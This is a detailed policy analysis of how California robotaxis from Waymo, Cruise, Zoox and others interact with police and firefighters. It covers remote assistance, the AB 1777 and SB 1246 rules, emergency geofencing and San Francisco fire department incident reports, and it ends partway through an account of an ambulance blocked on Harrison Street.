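A more plausible explanation is poor situational awareness, a weak grasp of what is around the vehicle, what it means and what may happen next. A driver coming down the street would have had time to notice the bus slow down, the lights begin to flash and the children waiting. A remote assistant joins partway through, sees the scene through cameras and is supposed to respond within seconds. Having a pool of assistants answer requests lets a small team serve a large fleet, but each assistant starts a request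 knowing almost nothing about the car's surroundings.

All seven companies told Markey their software would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox said its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", even if the person giving it had seen old information. Aurora said its trucks should remain safe even if nobody answers a request, because they can pull off the freeway by themselves.

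These are good protections against collisions. If an assistant suggests a path with a cyclist in it, the sensors can detect the cyclist and the car can wait. They are much less useful when the software requests an answer it can't work out itself, because it then has little basis for rejecting a wrong one. In Austin, the software was doing all the driving, but the car still broke the law because it relied on a wrong one-word answer from an assistant in Michigan.

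Waymo could reduce this risk by making it harder for an assistant to send a car past a possible school bus than to keep it waiting, since a mistaken "No" could lead to a child's death and an unnecessary wait lasts only a minute or two. It could require a second agent to agree before the car moves, or keep the car stopped for as long as its software detects signs that the bus may be loading. Either change would take more staff time or cause more delays, but only for the small share of requests that involve school buses.

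## How police and firefighters stop or move one vehicle

A police officer or firefighter doesn't need the company's help to keep a stopped robotaxi from driving off, but moving it usually requires a remote employee to send the car away or unlock its controls. California limits how long an official should wait to reach that employee, and from July 2028 it will also require companies to send a person to the scene.

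### How the car responds to sirens, hand signals and flares

Ideally, the car reacts before anyone has to call the company. According to Waymo's *California Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2024), its Jaguar cars detect emergency vehicles by their appearance, sirens and flashing lights, and yield to them whichever way they are heading. If a police car behind a Jaguar flashes its lights, the Jaguar should pull over when it finds a safe place and stay there until the traffic stop ends. It can unlock its doors and lower its windows so a Waymo employee can talk to the officer and confirm that the car may leave.

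To get a driverless testing permit in California, a company must certify that its system is designed to detect and respond to active emergency vehicles and first responders as state traffic law requires (California DMV rules, section 227.42(j)). The certification covers the system's design and doesn't measure how often a car misses a siren.

Hand signals are harder for the software, which has to notice a person in the road, decide whether that person is directing traffic, and work out what the gesture means. Putman's *Accreditors* reports that Waymo used feedback from emergency workers in San Francisco and Phoenix to develop a real-time response to hand signals. Its source is a Waymo press release, which is poor evidence of how reliably the feature works.

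Waymo's guide does not mention flares, but it lists "temporary traffic control devices" among the things the car's sensors detect, and that term normally covers flares as well as cones and barriers. After detecting a flare, the car must also determine which lane is closed and where to go instead. If the software can't determine this, it can send a request to a remote assistant, with the same risk of a wrong answer as in Austin.

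### Identifying the car and reaching the company

Each company has its own phone number and procedures, so a responder first has to know which company operates the car. Waymo's Jaguars are white, with sensors on the roof and front fenders and a blue band around the sensor housings. Teslas are easier to mistake for private cars. Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* tells responders to look for a "Robotaxi" label in gold lettering on the front and rear of a Model Y. In smoke or darkness, a small label is much harder to spot than a large sensor on the roof.

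Waymo runs a 24-hour hotline for emergency workers. Waymo asks callers for their name and agency, the car's number and license plate, and its location if they know it. An emergency worker who can reach the steering wheel can instead press a disengage button on it to call support staff, and then doesn't have to explain which car is in the way.

Responders need the hotline even when a robotaxi has passengers. Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025) tells them to assume that anyone inside during driverless operations is a rider and not the right company contact. In Nevada, Motional (2026) directs responders to its staff, who sit in the front seat or follow directly behind in another car, so a responder can talk to a trained person face to face within moments. But a company that sent a second car after every robotaxi would lose much of the benefit of removing the driver, so the practice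 is unlikely to continue in a large fleet.

### Keeping a stopped car where it is

Opening any door prevents a Waymo Jaguar from driving itself. If the doors are locked, the responder can call Waymo to unlock them or, if there is no time, break a window. Waymo tells responders to keep at least one door open until they have turned the car off or cut its 12-volt power. They should also chock the wheels, because the car can roll even when its software isn't driving.

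A Jaguar also won't drive itself when it is in Park, when its parking brake is on, or after an airbag has deployed. But nobody can operate the gear selector or parking brake by hand while the car is in autonomous mode, so keeping a door open is the practical way to stop it from driving off. This works without a phone signal or Waymo's permission, but only if the car is already stopped. To stop a moving robotaxi, an official has to rely on its response to lights and gestures, or call the company.

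Waymo's guide describes no emergency stop button for the public, and California does not require one. The Jaguar's ordinary start-stop button won't turn the car off in autonomous mode. An emergency stop button on the outside could be misused. A robber could use it to trap a passenger, or a prankster could use it to block a street, and the car couldn't tell either of them from a police officer. Stopping a car can also be more dangerous than letting it move, for example on a railroad crossing or in the fast lane of a freeway. The open-door rule gives people at the scene some of the same power, but locked doors limit who can use it.

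A firefighter working near a stopped robotaxi also needs to know whether it is about to move. A May 2024 draft of AB 1777 (LegiScan, *CA AB1777*, 2024) would have required each car to signal its status at least 100 feet ahead and behind. The signal could have shown that the system was off and the car would stay put, or that a remote operator was following an official's directions. Legislators left the signal out of the final law, which was a mistake because a firefighter laying hose past a quiet electric car has few other ways to tell whether it will move.

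### Driving or towing it away

The quickest way to clear a working robotaxi is often for remote staff to give it a new destination or path. If that fails, a responder may be able to drive it. For a Waymo Jaguar, the responder calls the company, gives a name and agency, and asks the representative to authorize manual mode. The representative may ask for proof of identity. If the responder can then change gear, the car is ready for a human driver.

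This works only for vehicles that still have steering wheels and pedals. Slashdot's *Tens of Thousands of US Emergency Workers Trained* summarizes a September 2025 Washington Post report about a session Zoox held for 20 emergency workers in Las Vegas in 2024. Responders could not yet shut off a Zoox by hand, though the company was working on it. If one of the nearly 6,000-pound shuttles blocked a road, pulling it was better than pushing it.

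Responders who can't get a Jaguar into manual mode can still turn it off by cutting two cables under the hood. Waymo tells them to open the hood, the trunk and all the doors first, but the trunk latch doesn't work in autonomous mode. The car can't shift out of Park once the cables are cut, so before cutting them, a firefighter should decide whether the car needs to be moved.

Waymo recommends towing its cars on a flatbed truck, because towing with any wheels on the ground can cause serious damage. The key must stay in the car, the electrical system must be on, and the tow operator must release the transmission from Park. If responders can't contact Waymo in an emergency, they may use any appropriate means to get the car off the road, although this will probably damage its sensors.

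| Task | Responder acting alone | With Waymo's help |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a stopped car in place | Open a door and leave it open | Staff immobilize the car |
| Get inside | Break a window | Staff unlock the doors |
| Turn it off | Cut the 12-volt cables | Staff authorize manual mode; responder presses the start-stop button |
| Drive it away | Not possible | Staff authorize manual mode |
| Remove it by truck | Any appropriate means, with probable sensor damage | Flatbed, with the electrical system on |

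Officials at the scene can immobilize a Waymo Jaguar by themselves, but they can drive it only if Waymo agrees. Requiring Waymo's agreement protects passengers from impostors, but a firefighter who urgently needs to move the car may have to wait on the phone.

### What AB 1777 requires

California addressed that wait in AB 1777, a 2024 law by Assembly Member Ting. Its contact and control duties took effect on July 1, 2026, according to CalMatters. They apply to companies whose vehicles operate without a human operator on board, and they are now in section 38751 of the Vehicle Code. The section covers "emergency response officials", a term that includes 911 dispatchers as well as police, firefighters and ambulance crews. It requires:

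- **A phone line.** The line must be free to public agencies and available whenever one of the company's cars is on a public road. A remote operator with "situational awareness" of all those cars must pick up within 30 seconds.
- **A voice device in each car.** An official near the car must be able to reach a remote operator who has situational awareness of it within 30 seconds of making a request.
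- **Control of the car.** On either channel, the operator must be able to immobilize the car, allow the official to move it, or cause it to move as the official directs.
- **Access to any override.** If the car has a system that lets someone physically present move it, the company must give police and firefighters access in an emergency and train them to use it.

The 30-second limit covers only the time it takes to reach a person. The law sets no deadline for moving the car, so a company could answer every call in ten seconds and still leave a lane blocked for half an hour. The word "or" in the control duty also leaves some doubt about what a company must be able to do. A literal reading might require only that an operator be able to immobilize the car. The better reading is that the operator needs all three abilities, because immobilizing a car doesn't help an official who needs it moved.

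Section 228.08(c)(10) of the California DMV's deployment rules requires companies to certify that they meet these duties for Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles weighing less than 10,001 pounds, which includes ordinary robotaxis. The certification follows the statute closely, including the 30-second requirement and the three ways of controlling the car, but it is looser in two places.

The statute requires the person who answers the phone to have situational awareness of all the company's vehicles on public roads, while the DMV requires it only for "the autonomous vehicle". The DMV's version is more realistic, since nobody can follow a thousand cars at once. The statute also requires that person to be able to control the car, but the DMV requires only that the company have remote staff who can. A company could meet the DMV's requirement with a call center that transfers officials to someone else.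 A regulation can't reduce a duty set by statute, so companies should follow the stricter wording.

Neither text requires a car to have a manual override, so Zoox can operate without one. The texts also don't require an override to work without the company's approval, so Waymo's manual mode is probably lawful. But that mode could be unavailable when officials need it most, if Waymo's phone line is overloaded or the network is down.

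The statute bars the DMV from renewing or reinstating a permit, or expanding its operational design domain, unless the company certifies full compliance. Deployment permits have no expiry date, so for a company in good standing, the rule matters mainly when it wants to expand that domain. This gives the DMV leverage over Waymo, which has been adding counties and road types, but much less over a company that doesn't plan to expand.

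### Interaction plans and training

Officials learn these procedures from the first responder interaction plan, which section 227.42(i) of the California DMV's rules requires for driverless testing. A company needs a plan that meets the same requirements to get a deployment permit. The plan must explain how to:

- recognize the car, approach it safely and tell whether it is driving itself
- reach remote staff by phone or through the car's voice link
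- deactivate autonomous mode and confirm that it is off
- find passengers, help them out and, if necessary, cut into the car
- disconnect the power and fight a fire
- drive, tow or otherwise remove the car from the road

The instructions must enable responders to remove the car "independently or in concert with" remote staff. The "or" again favors the company, since it allows a plan under which responders always need the company's cooperation to drive the car.

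A company must publish its plan and give local agencies the web address at least 10 business days before it starts driverless testing. It must review the plan at least once a year and update it based on incidents involving responders. If it changes its vehicles or operations in a way that materially affects responders, it must send the revised plan to the DMV and the California Highway Patrol before operating with those changes.

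The rules also require regular training that covers collisions, traffic stops, cars stuck in an active lane, and how to use any override. Waymo reports that it has trained more than 35,000 responders in person at over 150 agencies. In December 2025, it launched an online course with the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state road safety offices. The course is for police, firefighters, ambulance crews and tow-truck operators (GHSA, 2025).

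These are large numbers, but responders need to remember what they learned, possibly months later and in the dark. They also have to remember more than one procedure, because Waymo publishes separate guides for its Jaguar and Ojai vehicles, and each competitor has its own plan. California specifies the topics a plan must cover but lets each company decide how its controls work. A few actions that work on every robotaxi, such as opening a door to hold it in place, would probably help more than another training course.

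### What SB 1246 adds in 2028

SB 1246 passed its final votes by 65 to 11 in the Assembly and 28 to 7 in the Senate. AB 1777's rules on the phone line, voice device and override will continue when SB 1246 takes effect in July 2028. The new bill's main addition for responders is in-person help at the scene. Existing law does not require companies to provide help on site when their vehicles crash or block a road (Conklin, 2026, *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*). In its guide, Waymo promises a support team "when needed", which leaves the decision to Waymo.

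The new law calls this person a "local incident technician". Under the final text of SB 1246, a company must dispatch one immediately when it learns that a crash or other incident has left its car immobilized, blocking traffic or emergency access, creating a hazard, or needing help on site. It must also send one immediately if an emergency response official or a 911 dispatch center asks. For this purpose, officials include traffic control and parking enforcement staff. The technician must have the authority and ability to move the vehicle manually or tow it.

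Technicians can work for the robotaxi company or for a contractor. The contractor must either employ at least 50 technicians or use a tow operator that already has an arrangement with the Highway Patrol or another public agency. The second option makes sense because those operators already clear wrecks for the police. The 50-person minimum is harder to justify, since a firm with 20 well-placed technicians could reach a car sooner than one with 50 who are far away.

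SB 1246 also covers commercial vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals, such as Zoox's. Remote staff must be able to make the vehicle move as an official directs, put it in neutral so that the official can move it, or turn it off and keep it still. If they can't get it moved this way, the company must immediately send a technician or a tow operator, as the official requests. The DMV may not allow a company to deploy a vehicle that fails to comply.

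The law leaves some important details to state agencies. By July 1, 2028, the DMV must adopt guidelines on how quickly technicians should arrive, based on factors including whether the area is urban or rural, how serious the incident is, and whether the company has enough technicians for several incidents at once. Companies must also report technicians' response times every quarter, and the DMV must publish summary statistics for each company. The Commission on Peace Officer Standards and Training, which sets training standards for California police, must write uniform requirements for manual override training and certify each company's material. That should reduce the differences between companies' training, although the override controls can still differ.

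### From the first call to a fine

SB 1246 creates two civil penalties, which a court may impose if a city or county sues. The first is up to $5,000 for each violation of the section on technicians, such as failing to dispatch one immediately. The second is up to $10,000 for each commercial vehicle that obstructs or interferes with emergency or police operations for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician.

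The 30 minutes begin with that request. Any time the car spent in the way before then does not count, including time the official spent on the phone with remote staff. Suppose that a robotaxi blocks a fire engine in 2028 and the crew spends about four and a half minutes trying to get remote staff to move it:

| Time after first call | What happens | Legal consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | A firefighter calls the company | The 30-second limit starts |
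| 0:30 | Latest time for an operator to answer | A late answer breaks section 38751 but does not trigger either penalty |
| 0:30 to 5:00 | Remote staff try to move the car | No time limit |
| 5:00 | The firefighter requests a technician | Company must dispatch one immediately or risk a penalty of up to $5,000 |
| After 35:00 | The car is still in the way | Penalty of up to $10,000 becomes available |

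The firefighter could save several minutes by requesting a technician as soon as the operator answers, then canceling if remote staff get the car moving. The law appears to allow this. One provision refers to officials who have decided that remote staff can't reasonably handle the problem, but another requires the company to send a technician on request, without that condition. Fire departments would benefit from making an early request standard procedure.

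Even so, the larger penalty comes too late to help at a fire. The National Fire Protection Association's standard NFPA 1710 gives professional fire crews 80 seconds to get ready and the first engine four minutes to drive to the scene. The engine should therefore arrive within five minutes and 20 seconds of the crew receiving the alarm, less than a fifth of SB 1246's 30 minutes.

The penalty is more useful as an incentive for companies to keep technicians nearby, but it may be too small for that. It does not increase with each additional half hour, though a court must consider how long the obstruction lasted and what it caused. Keeping one technician on duty around the clock takes more than four full-time employees, so a company that expected only a few such penalties a year might find it cheaper to pay them than to hire those employees. The published response times could put more pressure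 on companies than the fines do, especially if the DMV considers those times when a company wants to expand.

### Arguments over the new law

*Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office, lists police, firefighters and unions among the bill's supporters. They mainly argue that public employees have been doing work that the companies should do. Cortese's office reported that a Highway Patrol officer took about 30 minutes to move one vehicle. If that is typical, a technician who needs 30 minutes to arrive would save the officer almost no time, so the DMV's guidelines for cities should set a considerably shorter arrival time.

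SEIU 1021's *SB 1246 advances, brings California one step closer* adds that local governments need to be able to fine companies that interfere with responders. The final law is weaker, because a city must go to court and a judge may consider circumstances beyond the company's control. Unions have an interest in the jobs the law creates, as they did in the dispute over where remote staff should work. The case for technicians still holds, because some failures, such as a dead computer or a flat tire, can't be fixed from a call center.

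Autonomous vehicle companies and their trade associations opposed the bill, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). In April, the Reason Foundation submitted objections from its researchers, who argued that the bill replaced performance-based standards with rigid, prescriptive rules and would reset a two-year effort that began with AB 1777 to modernize regulation.

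The first objection was stronger against the version reviewed, which included a staffing ratio that legislators later dropped. The remaining technician rules mostly set performance requirements. The company must get someone to the car, and the DMV will decide how quickly. The 50-person minimum for contractors is an exception, and the Reason Foundation's criticism fits it well.

The objection about timing also has some merit. AB 1777's contact duties had been in effect for only three months when the governor signed SB 1246, so nobody knew how well they worked. If remote staff can clear nearly every car within a minute or two of a call, companies will need few technicians to clear cars. But the new duties do not start until July 2028, which gives the DMV time to study immobilization reports before it sets response times. Those reports won't show how long an official spent on the phone, so the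 DMV would need to ask companies or police and fire departments for their call records to find out whether the 30-second rule works.

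## Clearing robotaxis from an emergency area

A phone call or a technician can deal with one robotaxi, but in an emergency such as a spreading gas leak, first responders also need to keep other robotaxis from entering the area. Since July 1, 2026, California officials have been able to send a company an "emergency geofencing message" directing it to keep its fleet out of an area. The company has two minutes to pass the order on to its cars, but the law sets no deadline for the cars to leave. There seems to be no published account of anyone using this power so far.

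### Who can send a message and what it contains

The power to clear robotaxis from an area comes from AB 1777, the same law that created the 30-second contact rules. Its text, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 38751* (2024), lets an official identify the area by street address, intersection, coordinates or any other customary method. Officials can use the power only in an emergency, which the law defines as a "sudden, unexpected occurrence" demanding immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services. A gas leak qualifies, but a parade does not, even if it causes heavy traffic.

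Police officers, firefighters, ambulance crews and 911 dispatchers can all send a message. A May 2024 draft, California Legislature's *Autonomous vehicles* (2024), also named traffic control officers, but the final text names peace officers instead. Traffic control officers might still qualify, because the list "includes, but is not limited to" the people it names. But a company could reasonably question a message from one of them, and that would be hard to settle during an emergency.

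The law sets no minimum rank for the sender and no maximum size for the area. In principle, one patrol officer could close half a city to a company's robotaxis, so police and fire departments should probably send messages through their dispatch centers. The law doesn't require the sender to specify the area's boundaries. If a message gives only an address, the company has to guess whether to avoid the building, the block or the neighborhood.

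### Enrolling with a company

An official who wants to start sending messages first notifies the company, which then has 30 business days, or about six weeks, to provide everything needed to send and receive them. The law creates no statewide channel, so a fire department in San Francisco would have to enroll with Waymo and Zoox separately and might end up with two procedures.

Section 227.42(f) of the California DMV rules requires companies applying for driverless testing permits to certify that they meet the same duties. Tesla still tests with drivers in California, so it doesn't have to certify this. An officer can ask the person in the driver's seat of a Tesla test car to turn around.

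Enrollment also lets the company verify senders in advance. Two minutes is little time to confirm that a stranger is a fire captain, and a forged message could clear robotaxis from a whole neighborhood. The DMV requires companies to certify that their vehicles meet industry standards for defending against false control commands. Those defenses might not catch a forged geofencing message, because the company itself would send the resulting order.

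The law is less clear about officials who haven't enrolled. It does not require enrollment to send a message, and it allows any "commonly available" means of communication, which could include a phone call. Read literally, this means the two-minute clock starts when an officer calls Waymo's hotline and asks it to keep cars off a burning street. A company would be unwise to dispute that during an emergency, but enrolling beforehand is safer for agencies than relying on this reading.

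### How long the area stays closed

Each message must give an initial duration, based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency. An official can extend it when necessary, and the law does not limit the number of extensions or the total time. Under section 228.08(c)(10) of the California DMV rules, the avoidance area stays in place for the initial duration or any longer period the official specifies.

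The area therefore reopens automatically unless someone extends the closure. This prevents a street from staying closed for days because someone forgot to reopen it, but a fire captain who expects a two-hour fire to last one hour has to remember to extend the closure while still fighting the fire. A dispatcher could keep track of the time more easily. The law doesn't specify how to reopen an area early, though presumably the official who closed it can tell the company that the emergency is over.

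### What the two-minute rule requires

Within two minutes of receiving the message, the company must "issue direction to its fleet to leave or avoid the area identified". If a message reaches Waymo at 3:00 p.m. and Waymo sends the order to its cars at 3:01, it has met the deadline, even if one of its cars is still inside the area at 3:20.

Cars can also enter the area before the order reaches them. At 25 miles per hour, a car travels about 4,400 feet in two minutes, so a robotaxi half a mile away at 3:00 could reach the fire without Waymo missing any deadline.

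Descriptions of the rule often make it sound stricter than it is. According to Used Car News' *State DMV Adopts Autonomous Vehicle Regs*, vehicles must "immediately exit" the area. The legal blog Inside Global Tech wrote that a company must direct its fleet "to leave and avoid the area within two minutes", which a reader could easily take as a deadline for the cars to leave.

The California DMV added to the confusion by describing the duty in two different ways in its April 2026 press release. It first wrote that any vehicle already inside the zone "must exit" and that no others may enter. Further down, it described the duty as directing fleets to leave. The first version resembles a rule the DMV had proposed a year earlier and then dropped.

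| Text | What it requires | When the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|
| DMV draft, April 2025 | No autonomous vehicle may operate in the area | When the agency that sent the message authorizes travel to resume |
| DMV rules, April 2026 | The company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes | At the end of the stated duration or any extension |
| DMV press release, April 2026 | Vehicles inside must exit, and no others may enter | When the incident ends |

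The California DMV's (2025) draft defined an avoidance area as a place where operating autonomous vehicles "is prohibited". Commenters objected that this conflicted with the Vehicle Code and went beyond AB 1777. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV says it agreed and replaced the prohibition with a duty to issue direction. It also matched its definitions of "emergency" and "emergency geofencing message" to the statute. The DMV identifies these commenters only as "stakeholders", but the companies had the most to gain from the change.

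The draft was seriously flawed because a literal ban on operating in an area would also have banned driving out of it, which is what officials wanted the cars to do. A company would also have broken the rule whenever traffic trapped one of its cars in the area.

But the DMV could have fixed this and still set a standard for the cars. For example, it could have barred them from entering after a few minutes and required those inside to leave as soon as they safely could. It probably had the authority, because section 38750 of the Vehicle Code lets it, in consultation with the Highway Patrol, add requirements it considers necessary for safe operation. Under the final rule, a company can meet its deadline every time without showing that its cars obey.

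The DMV also strengthened the rule by adding geofencing to the certifications that companies submit when they apply for a deployment permit or ask to change its conditions. The certification that AB 1777 requires before a company can expand its operational design domain doesn't cover geofencing. The DMV can also restrict or suspend a permit if a company's cars create an unreasonable risk, so a company whose robotaxis kept driving into fire scenes could face either penalty even if it had sent every order on time.

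### What the cars have to do

California lets each company decide how to turn a message into instructions for its fleet. At a minimum, the company has to mark the area on its map, send the boundary to its cars, and stop assigning trips there. Software could do this in seconds. An employee with a prepared procedure could probably do it in two minutes, but would not have time to consult a manager.

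The task is easier for cars outside the area, which can treat its streets as closed and plan another route, as they would for roadworks. A passenger going to an address inside will have to get out at the edge or choose another destination.

The rule makes no exception for people in the area who need a ride out. During a wildfire evacuation, a resident without a car might be unable to get a robotaxi. Keeping driverless cars away from a fire is usually sensible, but officials should consider who will lose transportation before they close a large residential area. They could send a message covering only the streets that fire crews need.

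A robotaxi already inside the emergency area has to find a way out. If it is taking a passenger to a destination outside the area, it may be able to continue the trip. An empty car parked at the curb may have to pull out into streets that fire engines are trying to use, and dozens of cars heading for the same exit could create a new traffic jam. Some cars will encounter closed roads or fire hoses and request help from a remote assistant, and in a large area many of those requests would arrive at the same time.

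Sometimes a robotaxi should stay where it is, because a car parked out of the way does less harm than one trying to pass a line of ambulances. The message has only two instructions, "leave" and "avoid", but an officer who wants a particular car to stay can use its voice link to ask the remote operator to immobilize it. The law does not specify whether the message or the officer's request takes priority. Companies should follow the officer beside the car, who can see what is around it.

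A robotaxi may also be unable to leave. On July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks show in the Presidio, a large park in San Francisco. Some ran out of power and had to wait for tow trucks, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). An order to leave would have done little to move a car with a dead battery or no open road ahead. To prevent the jam, someone would have had to keep the cars out before the crowd started to go home.

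### Failed links and stopped cars

The official sends the order to the company, which must then relay it to each car. If the company never receives the order, it has no duty to act, because its two minutes begin only on receipt. The law doesn't require the company to acknowledge the order, so the official might not know that it never arrived. Companies should still send an automatic confirmation that shows the boundary they have applied, so that a dispatcher can catch a wrong address.

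If the link between the company and its cars fails, some cars may not receive an order that the company issued on time. A car that misses the order may continue into the area unless it detects the emergency from flashing lights, cones or a firefighter's gestures. A car that received the order before losing contact can keep avoiding the area, provided that the company sent the boundary and the end time together. But it won't receive an extension, so it could return while the fire is still burning. A cautious company would program a disconnected car to stay out until it regained contact.

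The DMV's rules on lost links don't specifically require companies to explain how a disconnected car would learn about an avoidance area. This is a weakness because an earthquake or a citywide power outage could create emergencies and disrupt the network at the same time.

Remote staff, an official or a tow truck has to move a car that has already stopped and can't continue, because a geofencing message can't move it. From July 2028, fire departments should request a local incident technician separately, because a geofencing message won't start the 30-minute clock for the larger penalty under SB 1246.

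A robotaxi that drives through a closed area without getting stuck won't appear in the company's immobilization reports. AB 1777 doesn't require a company to report how many of its cars were in the area when a geofencing message arrived, or what time the last one left. Without both, the DMV can't tell how well a company's fleet responds.

### The record since July 2026

In the first five months after the power took effect, no agency appears to have publicly reported sending an emergency geofencing message. Officials may have used the power without announcing it, and there seems to be no public list of enrolled agencies. There is no evidence yet of how quickly a fleet clears an area on an official's order.

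The July 4 gridlock came only three days after the power took effect. Even if San Francisco had notified Waymo on July 1, the company could have taken until mid-August to complete the enrollment. The law also probably wouldn't have covered traffic after a fireworks show, because such traffic is expected, although an ambulance trapped in the jam might have changed that.

Mayor Daniel Lurie later wrote to California's transportation secretary that state rules did not adequately cover major incidents, "planned or not" (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). He asked for more transparency before, during and after major events, and for proof that robotaxi systems can handle large incidents. Lurie was right about planned events, which the geofencing power mostly excludes. For unplanned ones, the state had just created a power that nobody had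 had time to test. Waymo responded that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events and would keep working with city agencies.

The closest thing to a test came in October during Fleet Week, when crowds gather on San Francisco's waterfront to watch an air show. KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?* reports that city transportation officials kept Waymo and Zoox out of the entire Presidio and large parts of the Marina District and the Embarcadero. A San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency official said the decision drew on lessons from July 4. It was the first such restriction for Fleet Week, though the agency said it commonly geofences other large events, such as the Outside Lands music festival.

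These arrangements are older than the emergency power and probably separate from it, because a scheduled festival is not a sudden, unexpected occurrence. Cities don't issue robotaxi permits, so San Francisco may depend largely on the companies' cooperation. KQED published its article as the Fleet Week weekend began, too early to show whether the restriction worked.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies transportation technology, told ABC7 San Francisco that keeping robotaxis away from big events could work in the short term but not permanently. He pointed to riders such as a janitor going home in the middle of the night and an emergency room technician trying to get to the hospital. His objection will get stronger as more people depend on robotaxis, but it's weaker for a one-afternoon closure with extra buses, like the one for Fleet Week.

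A company has days to prepare for a planned closure, so its success there would show little about how it would respond to an order without warning. A better test would be a drill in which a fire department chose a few busy blocks, sent a message at a time the company didn't know in advance, and recorded when the last robotaxi left. The law authorizes messages only for real emergencies, so the company would have to agree to take part.

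## What the San Francisco incident records show

San Francisco firefighters have written reports on their encounters with driverless cars since April 2022. The reports describe single incidents in useful detail, but they don't reliably show how often robotaxis get in the way or whether the problem is getting better.

### The fire department's reports

At about 4 a.m. on April 5, 2022, Engine 12 was driving to a working fire with its lights and siren on when it came up behind a stopped garbage truck. The crew would normally have gone around it, but an empty Cruise car came the other way and stopped beside the truck, blocking the street. The engine waited until the garbage truck's driver ran over and moved it.

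That incident is the first in the San Francisco Fire Department's *Unusual Occurrence* file, which runs to August 22, 2023. Officers sent these reports up the chain of command, at first on a general form for unusual events. By June 2023 the incidents had become common, and the department renamed the form "Autonomous Vehicle Incident", according to Mission Local (2023). Mission Local counted 55 reports by August 8. Without duplicates, the file covers just under 70 incidents, only three of them from 2022. About two-thirds involved Cruise, and nearly all the rest involved Waymo.

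The city's count of incidents of every kind was much larger. In *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, a presentation to the CPUC, Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues (2023) reported almost 600 since driverless operations began, and thought this was probably a fraction of the total. Cruise and Waymo did not disclose how often their cars stopped unexpectedly or impeded responders.

In the fire department's file, robotaxis most often drove into an emergency scene or stopped at its edge. After a storm in March 2023, two Cruise cars drove through caution tape on Clay Street, caught a fallen trolley wire on their roofs and dragged it for half a block. The transit agency had already cut the power to the wire. In July, Truck 5 arrived at an occupied apartment building with fire coming out of a top-floor window. A stopped Cruise car blocked both places where the crew could have raised the aerial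 ladder. The crew waited 30 seconds, then gave up on the ladder and parked across the street.

Cars also stopped close behind fire trucks, which carry ladders that slide out of the back. In August 2023, Cruise cars did this to two crews on consecutive days, though neither crew needed its ladders. In another case, a Cruise car blocked the end of a street where paramedics were treating a patient, so the ambulance had to park around the corner.

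At least four times, a robotaxi kept a crew from leaving its station for a call. Waymo cars did this to Engine 2 twice in three days in June 2023. The first time, the passenger got out and walked away while the car stayed in front of the engine bay.

Several cars drove over fire hoses or stopped on them. One Cruise car apparently broke fittings worth several thousand dollars. In June 2023, a firefighter wedged a chock under a Waymo's tire to keep it off a hose, but the car drove over the chock, made a U-turn and left.

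About 20 reports record how long the obstruction lasted or how long the company took to respond. Roughly half of those times are between 5 and 10 minutes, but the range is wide.

| Date in 2023 | What happened | How it ended | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 21 | Waymo stopped in front of a battalion chief's vehicle | Car pulled over | About 1 minute |
| June 5 | Waymo blocked Engine 2's station | Car moved after a firefighter spoke to remote staff | Over 2 minutes |
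| April 20 | Cruise car edged into a fire scene | Firefighter chocked a wheel; remote operator backed the car out | 8 to 10 minutes after reaching Cruise |
| July 26 | Cruise car stopped beside an engine at a working fire | Car drove away | About 30 minutes |
| August 21 | Cruise car ran over a hose, then blocked a street | Technician came | About 45 minutes |

Remote staff were often little help. In May 2023, a Waymo employee told the crew of Truck 5 that nobody could move the car remotely and they would have to wait for someone to come. The crew drove the truck around the block instead, and the car left by itself. Nicholson and colleagues reported that both companies had cited mistakes by remote advisors when they reviewed sample incidents.

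Emergency lights sometimes kept stopped robotaxis from moving. When a Cruise car blocked Truck 12 in its station, the crew had to turn off all the truck's lights before the car would leave. Another crew turned its lights off on a freeway to get a stopped Waymo moving again. The software seems to have treated the lights as a reason to stay stopped, which is reasonable for a car that has already pulled over but not for one blocking the only way through.

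### The collision with a fire engine

Shortly after 10 p.m. on August 17, 2023, a fire engine hit the side of a Cruise car at Polk and Turk streets. The car's airbags went off and its passenger bumped her head, according to CBS News' *Driverless robotaxi crashes with fire truck in San Francisco; Passenger injured*. An ambulance took her to the hospital with injuries that Cruise believed were not severe.

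A firefighter at the scene told CBS that the car had not yielded. ABC7 San Francisco's *Driverless Cruise car struck by SF firetruck, injuring passenger, company says* (2023) quotes a firefighter telling police that it looked as if the car "lurched". Police said the engine had its lights and siren on, according to Fortune's *San Francisco orders Cruise to cut robotaxi fleet by half* (2023).

According to Cruise's *Further update on emergency vehicle collision* (2023), its car entered the intersection on a green light. Cruise said buildings hid the fire engine until it was very close, and the engine was in the oncoming lane, which it had used to get past a red light. The company said its car recognized the engine almost as soon as it came into view, detected the siren as soon as it was distinguishable from background noise, and braked, but too late to avoid the collision.

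Videos that ABC7 reviewed confirm that the fire engine was on the wrong side of the road, as engines often are when they pass stopped traffic. This supports one part of Cruise's account but doesn't settle whether its car should have stopped sooner. California drivers must yield to an emergency vehicle with its lights and siren on, even if they have a green light. The fire crew also had to make sure the intersection was clear.

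Cruise's best argument was that the blind corner would have hidden the fire engine from a human driver too. But a careful driver who hears a siren at a green light will usually wait until it's clear where the sound is coming from. Cruise later changed its software to slow its cars when they detect a siren, according to InsideEVs' *Cruise robotaxis upgraded after fire truck collision*. That suggests the company saw room for improvement.

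The day after the crash, Cruise agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet.

### The ambulance on Harrison Street

Three days before that collision, a city bus struck a pedestrian at Seventh and Harrison streets. In two reports, the ambulance crew described a patient with gasping breaths, no pulse in the limbs and the lowest possible score for consciousness. Harrison has four one-way lanes. A fire engine shielded the patient on the left, and the crew wrote that two stopped Cruise cars blocked both lanes on the right.

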